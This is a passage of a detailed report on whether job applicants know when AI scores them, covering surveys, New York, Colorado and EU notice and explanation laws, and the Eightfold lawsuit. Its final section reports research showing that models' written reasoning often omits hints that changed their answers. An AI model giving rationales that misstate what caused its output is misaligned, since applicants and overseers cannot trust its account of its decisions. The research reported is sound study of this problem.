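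The press release adds that 70% of candidates "were never clearly told upfront" that AI would be evaluating them, and that 21% found out only once the interview had begun. Greenhouse's chief people officer overstates this as "Seventy percent of job seekers weren't told AI was involved". According to Greenhouse's *AI interviews in hiring* (2026), the 70% refers only to US candidates who had experienced AI evaluation, and only to their most recent AI interview. If these are the same 63%, then about 44% of all the American respondents had an AI interview without clear warning. Some of them may have had an unclear warning rather than none.

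The European figures look worse. In the European version of Greenhouse's *AI interviews in hiring*, 13% of British and 9% of Irish candidates who had completed an AI interview said they had clear advance notice.

Greenhouse sells hiring software, including a voice AI product, so it benefits if people think AI interviews are already normal. It benefits less obviously from reporting that employers handle them badly, although part of its message is that employers should use its structured process instead. The respondents were active jobseekers, who encounter hiring software more often than other people do. Still, the survey suggests that general awareness among American jobseekers is now well above what Pew found among all adults in 2022, because anyone who reports an AI interview must know that such interviews exist.

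It is much less informative about the kind of case awareness Teresa lacks. A candidate who talks to a synthetic voice for fifteen minutes will usually work out what it is, even without a notice. The 21% who discovered the AI when the interview started did at least know about it, but an applicant can't tell from a careers page that a model will score their CV.

Another survey, Enhancv's *AI Hiring in 2026* (2026), covers AI evaluation of applications more broadly. In April 2026 Enhancv, which sells a CV builder, asked 1,066 American jobseekers whether the company they applied to had explicitly disclosed that it used AI to evaluate their application. Of these, 9.7% said it had done so clearly, 5.6% said the disclosure was in the fine print, 68.5% said no and 16.2% did not know.

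Enhancv concludes that 84.7% of candidates are "operating in the dark", but its question cannot show that. If the haulage firm's owner read Teresa's CV without using AI, "no" is the correct answer and nobody has hidden anything from her. The 68.5% who answered "no" include both applicants whose employer used AI without telling them and applicants whose employer never used it.

### Blaming a model that may not have been there

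Enhancv also asked who was responsible for rejections that came without human feedback. About half of the sample, 538 people, had received at least one in the past year. Of these, 63.8% believed AI had made the decision, 13.9% thought a person had, and 22.3% said they had no way of knowing. People in the first two groups would probably have found it hard to justify their answers.

Recruiters give a very different account. For *Does the ATS Reject Your Resume?*, Enhancv interviewed 25 of them in the United States in September and October 2025 about their applicant tracking systems (ATS), the software that stores and sorts applications. Of the 25, 23 said their system did not automatically reject anyone for the content or format of a CV. Many blamed the number of applications instead. Some roles drew 2,000 applicants, and several recruiters said they stopped reviewing applications once they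 had enough good candidates. About half said that applying early helps, because they read applications in the order they arrive.

If that is right, many applicants who blame a model were never judged at all. Their CVs arrived after the recruiter had stopped reading, and they later got the same email as everyone else who wasn't chosen. Others failed a knockout question, such as whether they have the right to work in the country or hold a required licence, and 84% of the recruiters used such questions. If a rejection arrives seconds after an applicant presses "submit", a computer probably sent it. But the employer's own fixed rule can do that as easily as a model can, so the timing of Derek Mobley's 1:50 a.m. rejection doesn't show whether a model judged him.

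The gap between the 63.8% of applicants who blame AI and the 8% of recruiters whose systems reject on content doesn't show that most of the suspicion is mistaken, because Enhancv asked the two groups different questions. It asked applicants who was responsible, and it asked recruiters whether the software rejects people by itself. Teresa's recruiter could truthfully say that it doesn't, and Teresa could still rightly blame the model's ranking.

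College Recruiter's *Stop gaslighting job seekers*, an opinion piece from a job board, argues that if an algorithm puts you at the bottom of 500 applicants and the recruiter looks at the top 20, "that algorithm rejected you". Enhancv's article concedes that a low match score can push an applicant to the bottom of the pile when there are many applications. In its sample, 44% of the systems had an AI or "fit" score. Most of the recruiters who used the score said they treated it as a guide and checked each candidate themselves.

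The recruiters' accounts may also be unreliable. The 25 recruiters were talking to a company that might publish their words, and "I look at every application" is the respectable answer. The article is also inconsistent about the two exceptions. In one passage they use Bullhorn and BambooHR, but in another a recruiter who uses Phenom rejects low scorers automatically. Larger surveys of hiring managers don't settle the matter because their results on automatic rejection vary so widely.

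Better evidence that employers can misdescribe their own process comes from Britain. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its main finding is that many employers who automate recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions", with fewer safeguards than the law requires. The employers volunteered to talk and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding depends on what they chose to describe. Still, their own descriptions gave the regulator that impression, so a recruiter's assurance that people make all the decisions deserves some caution.

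The applicants' side is weak for a simpler reason, which is that they were guessing. Seventeen of the 25 recruiters had heard jobseekers repeat a claim from LinkedIn or TikTok that software rejects most CVs. Another five blamed career coaches and CV blogs for the claim. Enhancv traces the rumour to a figure of 75%, which people repeat without a source. Someone who believes that figure will suspect AI after any silent rejection, even from an employer that uses no AI.

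Mistaken suspicion also does some harm. If Teresa blames a model for the haulage firm's decision, she may rewrite her CV to suit a model that wasn't involved, when the owner simply wanted someone with a lorry licence. She may also complain about the wrong thing, and an employer that receives several complaints about software it doesn't use will find it easier to dismiss a later complaint that might be justified.

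### What a survey cannot find out

How much of the 63.8% is mistaken depends on a number that Enhancv did not have, namely how many of those 538 people a model had really judged. Take 100 silently rejected applicants, of whom 64 blame AI, and suppose that their suspicion has no connection with the truth. The same survey result then fits very different worlds:

| If a model judged | Rightly blame AI | Wrongly blame AI | Judged, but don't blame AI |
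|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of the 100 | 19 | 45 | 11 |
| 90 of the 100 | 58 | 6 | 32 |

In the first scenario the main problem is false belief, and in the second it is that a third of the applicants were judged and don't suspect it. Interviewing more applicants would not show which scenario is true.

The people in the last column are the hardest to survey. Someone who has never suspected a judgment cannot report one, and a researcher who asks them about "the AI that assessed you" will either confuse them or alert them to the judgment. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked people about their own experience of chatbots but not of uses such as loan assessment, because "people would probably find it difficult to say whether they had experienced them". That was the right decision, but it leaves one of the best available surveys with no data on case awareness of the judgments that matter most here.

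The missing number is in the records of the deployers or their vendors. A study could choose an employer that uses a model to score applicants for some vacancies but not others, sample 500 applicants from each group, and contact them shortly after the outcome. The researchers would first ask how applicants thought the company had decided and only then mention AI, because Rigotti and colleagues' respondents recognised more AI use once they had seen examples.

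Comparing scored and unscored applicants helps separate awareness from guessing. Suppose that 150 of the 500 scored applicants, or 30%, believe that a model assessed them. If 140 of the 500 unscored applicants believe the same, almost all of the 150 were guessing, and real case awareness is close to 2%. If only 20 of the unscored applicants believe it, most of the 150 had learned it from somewhere. The unscored group also gives the rate of mistaken suspicion, which a survey of applicants alone cannot provide.

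None of the surveys described here matched people's answers to such records. The closest thing is Workday's comparison of employers that had and had not switched on a disputed tool, but it relies on outcomes reported by people suing the company, and nobody asked a random sample what they believed.

The surveys also do not report whether people knew which model had assessed them. Most respondents could not have said whether a model was involved at all. To check someone's answer about which model it was, a researcher would need the vendor's log of which model it called on the day of the assessment and the employer's list of who was scored.

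Some companies clearly have the records, as Bommasani and colleagues' data from pymetrics show. Getting an employer to agree to a survey as well is harder, because the results could document how many applicants it had left uninformed. The employers that agreed would probably be the ones that already tell applicants, so the study would overestimate how well informed applicants are. It would also miss cases where a recruiter pastes ten CVs into a chatbot, because the employer's records would list those applicants as not judged by a model.

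## Telling people before the judgment

Nobody told Teresa that a model would score her CV. Whether the supermarket chain broke the law by not telling her depends mostly on where she lives and where the job is.

A notice is a statement, given before or at the time of the judgment, that the deployer uses a model. Laws that require a notice must specify who gives it, when, where and what it contains. They all make the deployer give it, which in hiring means the employer and, in New York, employment agencies too. None of the laws below requires the vendor or the model developer to tell Teresa anything, although some require the vendor to inform the employer.

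| Law | Who receives the notice | When | Where | Contents | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Candidates and employees who live in the city | At least 10 business days before use | For candidates: careers section of the website, job posting, email or post | That the employer will use the tool, what qualifications and characteristics it assesses, how to request an alternative | In force since July 2023 |
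| Illinois, HB 3773 | "An employee" | Left to state rules | Left to state rules | That the employer uses AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California, privacy regulations | People whose data a covered business will process with the tool | At or before the collection of the data | Prominently, where the business deals with the person | The specific purpose, how the tool works, rights to opt out and to get information | Duty applies from 1 January 2027 |
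| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Consumers, including job applicants | Before use | A prominent public posting or nearby link is enough | That the deployer uses the tool, how to get more information | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Ontario, Employment Standards Act | Readers of a public job advertisement | When the employer advertises | In the advertisement | That the employer uses AI to screen, assess or select applicants | In force since 1 January 2026, for employers with 25 or more employees |
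| EU AI Act, Article 26(7) | Workers and their representatives | Before use at the workplace | Not specified | That the system will be used on them | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | People about whom a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions | Not specified | Not specified | That the system is used on them | Applies from 2 December 2027 |

### How little a notice can contain

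New York requires at least ten business days between the notice and the use of the tool, but the employer can post the notice long before Teresa applies. If the chain puts a statement in the careers section of its website in March, it can score an application in June within seconds of receiving it. The waiting period protects her only if she had already read the page.

The notice must also explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the City of New York's rules don't require employers to provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this when it describes a right to "opt out". Teresa could follow the instructions and still get the same score, and her only guaranteed way to avoid the tool would be not to apply. The employer must also publish on its website what type of data the tool collects, where the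 data comes from and how long the employer keeps it, and explain how to request those details in writing.

Colorado's section 1704(1) requires a "clear and conspicuous" notice to the consumer. Section 1704(2) lets the deployer comply by keeping a prominent public notice where people can reasonably find it when they deal with the company, instead of notifying each applicant. A link close to the application form would do. Teresa need not open it, and the chain need not check whether anyone does. The Colorado General Assembly put most of the detail into a separate disclosure after an adverse outcome, so the notice mainly directs people to further information.

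In general, the laws that cover the most tools require the least information. Ontario's duty applies whenever an employer uses AI to screen, assess or select applicants, and one sentence in the job advertisement satisfies it. California requires a much fuller notice, which must explain the business's specific purpose for using the tool, the kinds of personal information that affect the output, and how the business uses that output. But under California's regulations, the duty doesn't apply if a recruiter properly reviews each score. Employers can also refuse to let applicants opt out of hiring software used only to assess their ability to do the job, provided the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

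Illinois makes it a civil rights violation for employers to use AI in recruitment, hiring and other employment decisions without giving notice. The act refers to notice to "an employee", which could exclude Teresa because she was never hired. But the act also covers recruitment, and that part of the duty would protect nobody if it excluded applicants. The act leaves the state's Department of Human Rights to make rules on when and how employers must give notice, and in what circumstances.

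Illinois has had a more demanding law since 2020 for AI analysis of video interviews. Before the interview, the employer must tell the applicant about the analysis, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it assesses, and obtain consent. Maryland requires a signed waiver before an employer uses facial recognition in an interview. Legislators have found it easier to require consent when the applicant is already on camera than when a model processes a CV without the applicant's knowledge.

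Of the two EU duties, Article 26(7) covers only workers, so Teresa would depend on Article 26(11). That paragraph sets no time for the notice and requires only that the deployer tell people they are subject to the system. Recital 93, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the information should include the system's purpose and the type of decisions it makes. Recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties by themselves.

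Article 13 of the GDPR already protects some European applicants. When an organisation collects someone's data, it must tell them if it will make a solely automated decision about them, and give them meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences. After the SCHUFA ruling, this rule probably covers Teresa's ranked list. It doesn't help an applicant whose score was one influence among several. Article 26(11) of the AI Act should fill that gap in December 2027.

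### Dates that moved and laws under attack

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed those EU duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring and the Act's other listed uses.

Colorado's first attempt, a 2024 act that required notices and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that the department argued the act violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by requiring developers to discriminate by race, sex and other characteristics. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge paused enforcement the following Monday until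 the court had ruled on a motion xAI was planning. Colorado's attorney general had joined the request to suspend the deadlines in the case.

On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the 2024 act. The new act drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). This removes most of what the Justice Department attacked. A company could still object that a compulsory notice infringes its freedom of speech, but a short factual statement is much harder to challenge than a duty to prevent discriminatory results.

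Some published accounts of when the new act takes effect are confusing. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, treats the pause as still in effect and as casting doubt on the January date. But the judge ordered the pause 17 days before Polis signed the new act, and it concerned penalties under the old one. Davis Polk says the January date depends on the attorney general finishing the accompanying rules, but lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on their blog Byte Back (2026), expect the statutory duties to apply either way. Their reading fits better, since the act's duty to give notice doesn't depend on any rule. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* also gives 1 January 2027 as the date, without conditions.

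The rules will still affect who has to give notice. The attorney general scheduled a hearing for 26 October on the draft of 11 August, which offered two tests for when an output "materially influences" a decision. One covers any output whose effect was more than trivial, and the other covers only outputs that were a substantial factor. Byte Back thinks the second would exempt more employers. The law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) says the choice will decide whether some of the most common recruiting tools are covered. Teresa's ranking should meet either test, because the recruiter looked at nothing else about her.

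The challenge in Colorado is part of a wider federal effort. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress has not passed a general AI law that would override the states. In July 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported a further federal proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which had already been repealed. Both the lawsuit and the proposal targeted rules on discrimination. Rules that only require notice have attracted less federal attention, though an employer with offices in several states might reasonably wait to see whether that lasts.

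States keep adding laws. Connecticut's governor signed Public Act 26-15 on 2 June 2026, and Mills reports that its disclosure duties for employers using automated hiring tools start on 1 October 2027. Since October 2026, the act has also required employers filing the advance notices that US law requires for mass layoffs to disclose whether AI or other technological change led to the layoffs. Workers can learn from this why jobs are disappearing, but not whether a model helped choose whom to lay off.

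California's 2026 session also produced many AI and privacy bills. The most prominent one that Mills describes as signed, SB 813, provides for independent organisations to verify AI companies' safety claims, so it does nothing for applicants. The state's main requirement to notify applicants is still the one in its privacy regulations.

### What New York employers published

New York's law has the longest record of any of these, and it is discouraging. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the notices and annual bias audit reports that Local Law 144 requires. A bias audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, or gives them high scores.

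The researchers started from employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, added others such as leading internship providers, and drew a random sample of 391. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after the law took effect, the students searched as a keen applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

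| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. Even employers that complied made them hard to find. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice, often without success. Some employers put the information in the website's footer, others in a careers FAQ, a drop-down menu or a PDF. Several documents that students took for notices were statements that the company did not use such tools or did not rely on them alone. Only three of the notices mentioned what types of data the tool collected and used.

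It would be easy to conclude that 96% of the employers with New York jobs were breaking the law, but the study can't show that. The duty to give notice applies only to employers whose tools meet the city's definition, and nobody outside the companies knows how many do. If exactly 12 of the 267 had such a tool, all of them complied. Suppose instead that 27% did, which is the share of organisations that SHRM found using AI in recruiting two years later. That makes 72 employers, and 12 notices would mean that about 17% complied. The researchers call this problem "null compliance". They list seven explanations for finding nothing, and the law treats these very differently:

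| Why the students found nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it is using the tool |
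| It sends notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice goes |
| It published the documents where few would look | Perhaps, since website postings must be "clear and conspicuous" |

The students did not submit their applications, to protect them from any consequences. They could not have seen a notice that arrived by email, so the count of 13 is probably too low. The sample also leans towards employers that recruit graduates, and warehouses or supermarkets may behave differently.

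Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may be right, but each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it. The duties to post a notice and publish an audit depend on the same definition, so an employer that posts a notice without an audit more or less admits that it is using an unaudited tool. Publishing the audit is also risky, because poor results could help someone sue for discrimination. An employer with doubts about its tool therefore has good reasons to decide that the law doesn't cover it, and as a side effect Teresa gets no notice. More encouragingly, one employer that uses these tools elsewhere said it had stopped using them for New York jobs because of the law.

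Later evidence on the audits is consistent with this. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. The city keeps no central list, so they searched careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites, and saw some employers replace an old report with a new one at the same address. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, but not all of that software scores applicants and not all of those companies hire in New York, so the comparison overstates the gap.

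### How the city looked for violations

The fines could be large in theory. The first violation, and any others on the same day, can cost up to $500 each, and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 for each of 365 days, but add that it is unclear whether the city would count violations per tool, applicant or vacancy. If each applicant without a notice were a separate violation, a vacancy like Teresa's with 1,000 applicants living in the city could alone cost close to $1.5 million, or up to $500,000 if all the violations fell on the first day.

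An employer weighing that risk would also consider how likely the city is to notice. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The city relies mainly on complaints, so the auditors made test calls to its 311 helpline. Of the calls about hiring tools, 75% never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

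Applicants who got no notice usually don't know there is anything to complain about, so even a perfect helpline would receive few calls from them. Very few complaints could mean that nearly everyone complies or that hardly anyone knows to complain, and the department declined the comptroller's recommendation to investigate which it was.

The department reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and public posting. The department had not used its own procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

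The choice of companies matters more than the difference between 1 and 17. All 32 came from lists, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits. The city therefore did not check any employer that had published nothing. This gives employers another reason to stay silent, since publishing an imperfect audit brought scrutiny they could have avoided.

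The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources kept it reliant on complaints. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training and better reviews of audits, including demonstrations of the tools. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The changes should mainly help applicants who already suspect something.

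### What a useful notice would contain

An Ontario employer could comply with one sentence: "We use artificial intelligence to screen, assess or select applicants for this position." This is better than no notice because it refers to a particular job, but it could describe a model that rejects people outright, one that ranks applications, or one that only checks for a driving licence. Many employers write that they "may" use AI, which is even less useful. Such a notice gives readers general awareness, which most online job applicants probably already have, but no case awareness.

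A notice for Teresa's vacancy could be more specific in about 60 words:

> We use an AI tool to score every CV for this job from 0 to 100. It looks for three years in logistics, experience of supervising staff and knowledge of stock-control software. A recruiter reads the highest-scoring applications first and may not reach the rest. If you would like a person to read yours without the score, you can write to the recruitment team by 14 June.

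The second sentence would have helped Teresa most. The model marked her down because her CV didn't mention stock-control software. If she had used such software for six years and never thought to write it down, she could have added it. Employers would most like to leave out the third sentence, because they would be admitting that no person will read some applications. It is also the only part that explains what the score does.

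If 200 of the 1,000 applicants accepted the last sentence's offer of a human reader, the recruiter would need another ten hours at three minutes a CV. An employer that can't spare the time should leave the offer out, as New York's rules allow, since making the offer and ignoring the replies is worse than not making it. In Colorado and California, the notice would also need a link to further information.

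Where the notice appears matters as much as its wording. It belongs in the job advertisement and again beside the submit button, because applicants often arrive from a job board and never see the employer's careers page. It should be separate from the privacy policy, the equal-opportunities statement and the other documents the Cornell students got lost in. Wright and colleagues cite earlier research estimating that reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take hundreds of hours a year, so applicants will not read a notice that looks like one.

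Employers could also post too many notices. If every employer posts one to be safe, including a haulage firm whose owner reads all 30 CVs himself, applicants will learn to ignore them, and some will blame a model for a decision a person made. Notices inform applicants only if employers that don't use a model don't post them.

Even if employers published the better version, applicants might not see or understand it. The Cornell students tested whether a trained person could find a notice in half an hour, and Rigotti and colleagues asked people what they remembered being told. Neither study showed applicants a notice and then checked what they thought would happen to their CV.

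That would be fairly easy to test. An employer could randomly show applicants for the same job either the one-sentence notice or the longer one, then ask them a day later how the employer would choose whom to interview and whether they could request a human reader. If 30% of those who saw the short version and 40% of those who saw the long one answered correctly, the researchers would need about 350 replies per version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. They should also record how many applicants overlooked the notice on their screen. Otherwise, they might blame the wording for wrong answers from people who never read it.

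## Explaining the outcome afterwards

An explanation comes after the outcome and concerns one person, whereas a notice goes to every applicant in the same words before they are judged. Teresa's explanation would have to account for her score of 71, her 212th place and the rejection email.

An explanation can tell someone that a model took part, what data it used, and why it reached its result. In Teresa's case, software scored her CV and the recruiter never opened it. The model used her CV, the recruiter's three criteria and the vendor's standing instruction. It supposedly reached its result because her CV didn't mention stock-control software. A company can supply any of these three parts without the others, and the main laws differ in which they require.

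| Law | That a model took part | What data it used | Why it reached its result | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act, if the score is a "consumer report" | Only that the employer obtained a report | A copy of the report | Only what the report contains | Before the refusal |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Yes, and its role | On request | Not in the act, but draft rules would require the main reasons | Within 30 days of the decision, from 1 January 2027 |
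| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | On request, for solely automated decisions | On request | On request, in terms the person can understand | Normally within a month of the request |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | On request, for high-risk systems | Not specified | The main elements of the decision | On request, probably from 2 December 2027 |

### A copy before the refusal

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) is the only one of these laws that makes an employer show its evidence before its decision is final. Congress passed it in 1970 to regulate companies that compiled files on people and sold them to lenders, insurers and employers. A Senate report on the bill warned that someone who doesn't know a report caused their rejection "has no opportunity to be confronted with the charges against him".

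When an employer buys a report on an applicant, the procedure is as follows:

1. The employer tells the applicant in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and gets their permission.
2. Before refusing the applicant because of the report, it gives them a copy and a description of their rights.
3. The applicant can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete, and the company that compiled the report must investigate.
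4. If the employer still wants to refuse after a reasonable wait, it sends a final notice, as Fisher Phillips explains.

A lender can refuse an application before explaining why, but a separate law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, then requires it to give the applicant the specific reasons or explain how to get them.

If Teresa's score were a consumer report, she would see the 71 and its rationale before the chain rejected her, and could reply that she has used stock-control software for six years. Software could send the 950 copies as easily as it sent the 950 rejections, but the chain would have to wait for replies and read them.

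### Kistler v. Eightfold

The question in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* is whether a hiring score is a consumer report. Eightfold sells a hiring platform to more than 100 employers, including Microsoft, Starbucks and PayPal. In December 2025 Erin Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied through PayPal's website for two senior product jobs. The link for submitting her details included "eightfold.ai/careers". She did not get an interview. On 20 January 2026 she and Sruti Bhaumik, a project manager, sued Eightfold, but not the employers, in a California state court on behalf of applicants in the same position.

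Their lawyers, Sagafi, Aaronson and colleagues (2026), used Eightfold's own publications in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* to describe the company's Match Score, which runs from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. A language model first compares the job with the candidate's profile. The platform then calculates measures such as the overlap in skills, the candidate's likely future job titles and their resemblance to people who have done the job well. It combines these into a prediction, using tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes. Eightfold trains its own model for this, whereas Teresa's platform sends a prompt to someone else's.

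Kistler and Bhaumik say that Eightfold also gathers social media profiles, location data and records of internet activity, and that applicants can neither see nor correct any of it. They plead this part "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but cannot yet prove it, which is unsurprising because their complaint is that nobody showed them the data.

Eightfold denies the allegations. It says its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers", according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), and that it does not scrape social media. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argues that it makes software that employers build into their own HR systems for internal use, and that the FCRA doesn't cover software that analyses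 information people have supplied.

The FCRA's wording helps the applicants. It defines a consumer reporting agency as a business that regularly engages in "assembling or evaluating" information on people to supply reports to others. A report is any communication bearing on matters such as someone's "personal characteristics" that an employer uses as a factor in hiring. A score sold to employers seems to fit. But Eightfold objects that, read this broadly, the law might also cover a company that only rents out a tool that employers use to evaluate their own applicants.

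The source of the data may therefore decide the case. Eightfold looks more like a software supplier if it processes only what applicants sent to PayPal, and more like a background-check company if it adds facts from elsewhere. Sagafi and colleagues point out that Eightfold's privacy policy lists LinkedIn, GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow as sources. Both sides could be right about where the data comes from if Eightfold regards a public LinkedIn profile as something the candidate has "intentionally shared".

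In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that enforces the FCRA, issued guidance that supported the applicants. The bureau said a company could be "assembling" or "evaluating" information if it drew on sources other than the employer receiving the score, or collected people's data to train a scoring algorithm for employers. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025. The statute did not change, but the court must now interpret it without the agency's help.

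Eightfold moved the case to the federal court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on the motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green wrote about the case around the start of September. A ruling for the applicants at this stage would only let the case continue, but it would give vendors reason to worry. The FCRA allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per violation, so one violation for each of 1,000 applicants could cost up to $1 million. A similar California law sets a minimum of $10,000 for each person, but not in class actions like this one.

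Even then, Teresa might gain nothing. Her platform added no outside facts about her. The foundation model's developer trained it on a lot of text, some of it about people, but not to score workers. For her to benefit, a court would have to hold that evaluating a CV is enough by itself.

### Colorado's thirty days

Colorado's new act covers Teresa's kind of score more directly because it applies regardless of where the data came from. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the employer must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, explain the applicant's rights, and provide a simple way to request more information, including the tool's name and the types and sources of personal data.

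The act doesn't expressly require the employer to say why the tool produced its result, but the state's draft rules would. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), employers would have to give specific principal reasons. "Internal standards or policies" would not be specific enough, but "credit score and length of employment" would. If a score was among the reasons, employers would have to disclose it and the personal data behind it. They would also have to describe what any human reviewers did. The act requires final rules by 1 January 2027.

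Under the draft, Teresa's rejection might read like this:

> We did not select you for an interview for the logistics coordinator job. An automated tool gave your CV 71 out of 100, based on the work history and skills you listed. A recruiter read the 50 CVs with the highest scores and did not read yours. The main reason for your score was that your CV did not mention stock-control software. You can ask to see and correct the data we used, and ask for a person to review the decision.

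She could then correct factual errors, such as the platform recording her six years in the warehouse as two, but the act does not require the employer to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If she thinks her score of 71 is too low, her remedy is human review. The reviewer must look at the primary evidence, have authority to change the decision and not default to the tool's output. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the draft rules would also require the reviewer to be independent of the original decision-maker where feasible and able to work without the tool.

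Employers have to provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Reading all 950 unopened CVs at three minutes each would take 47.5 hours, which the chain would surely call unreasonable. But if only one applicant in ten asked for a review, the reading would take less than five hours. The more serious weakness is that somebody else may have the job by the time Teresa asks. And if the chain ignores her, she can't sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce these rights.

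### What Europeans can ask for

The GDPR gives people a right to ask whether an organisation has made a solely automated decision about them and, if it has, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". They can also ask for a person to intervene and can contest the decision. Since the SCHUFA ruling, these rights can apply to a company that only supplies the score.

The EU's Court of Justice explained what "meaningful" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. The agency resisted giving her a full explanation, arguing in part that its method was a trade secret.

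The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right of access. A national law cannot simply exclude trade secrets from that right.

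Like the GDPR's duty to give notice, this right applies only to solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act is broader and lets a person who has suffered a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives them that right. An employer could not avoid this duty by having a recruiter make the final choice. The high-risk rules for hiring don't apply until 2 December 2027, so Article 86 probably has little effect on hiring before then.

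The GDPR right is less settled. Its scope depends on Article 22, which the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals may change. The proposals would also let organisations refuse or charge for an access request if the person abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer could raise that objection when a rejected applicant wants her score as evidence for a discrimination claim.

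### The reason the model writes

Laws that require reasons put pressure on vendors to produce them. Fisher Phillips warns that if Colorado adopts its draft rules, employers there won't be able to use a tool whose vendor cannot supply the principal reasons behind an individual output. Vendors that use foundation models appear to have these reasons already, because the model writes a rationale with every score.

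The rationale may not describe what caused the score. A language model writes its output a piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the vendor's prompt asks for the score first, the model has already written "71" when it starts on the reasons, so the reasons cannot have affected the score. If the prompt asks for the reasons first, they can influence the score, but so can parts of the CV that they don't mention.

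Researchers can measure how often a model's explanation leaves out something that influenced its answer by adding a known influence and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not a sign that the explanation was complete.

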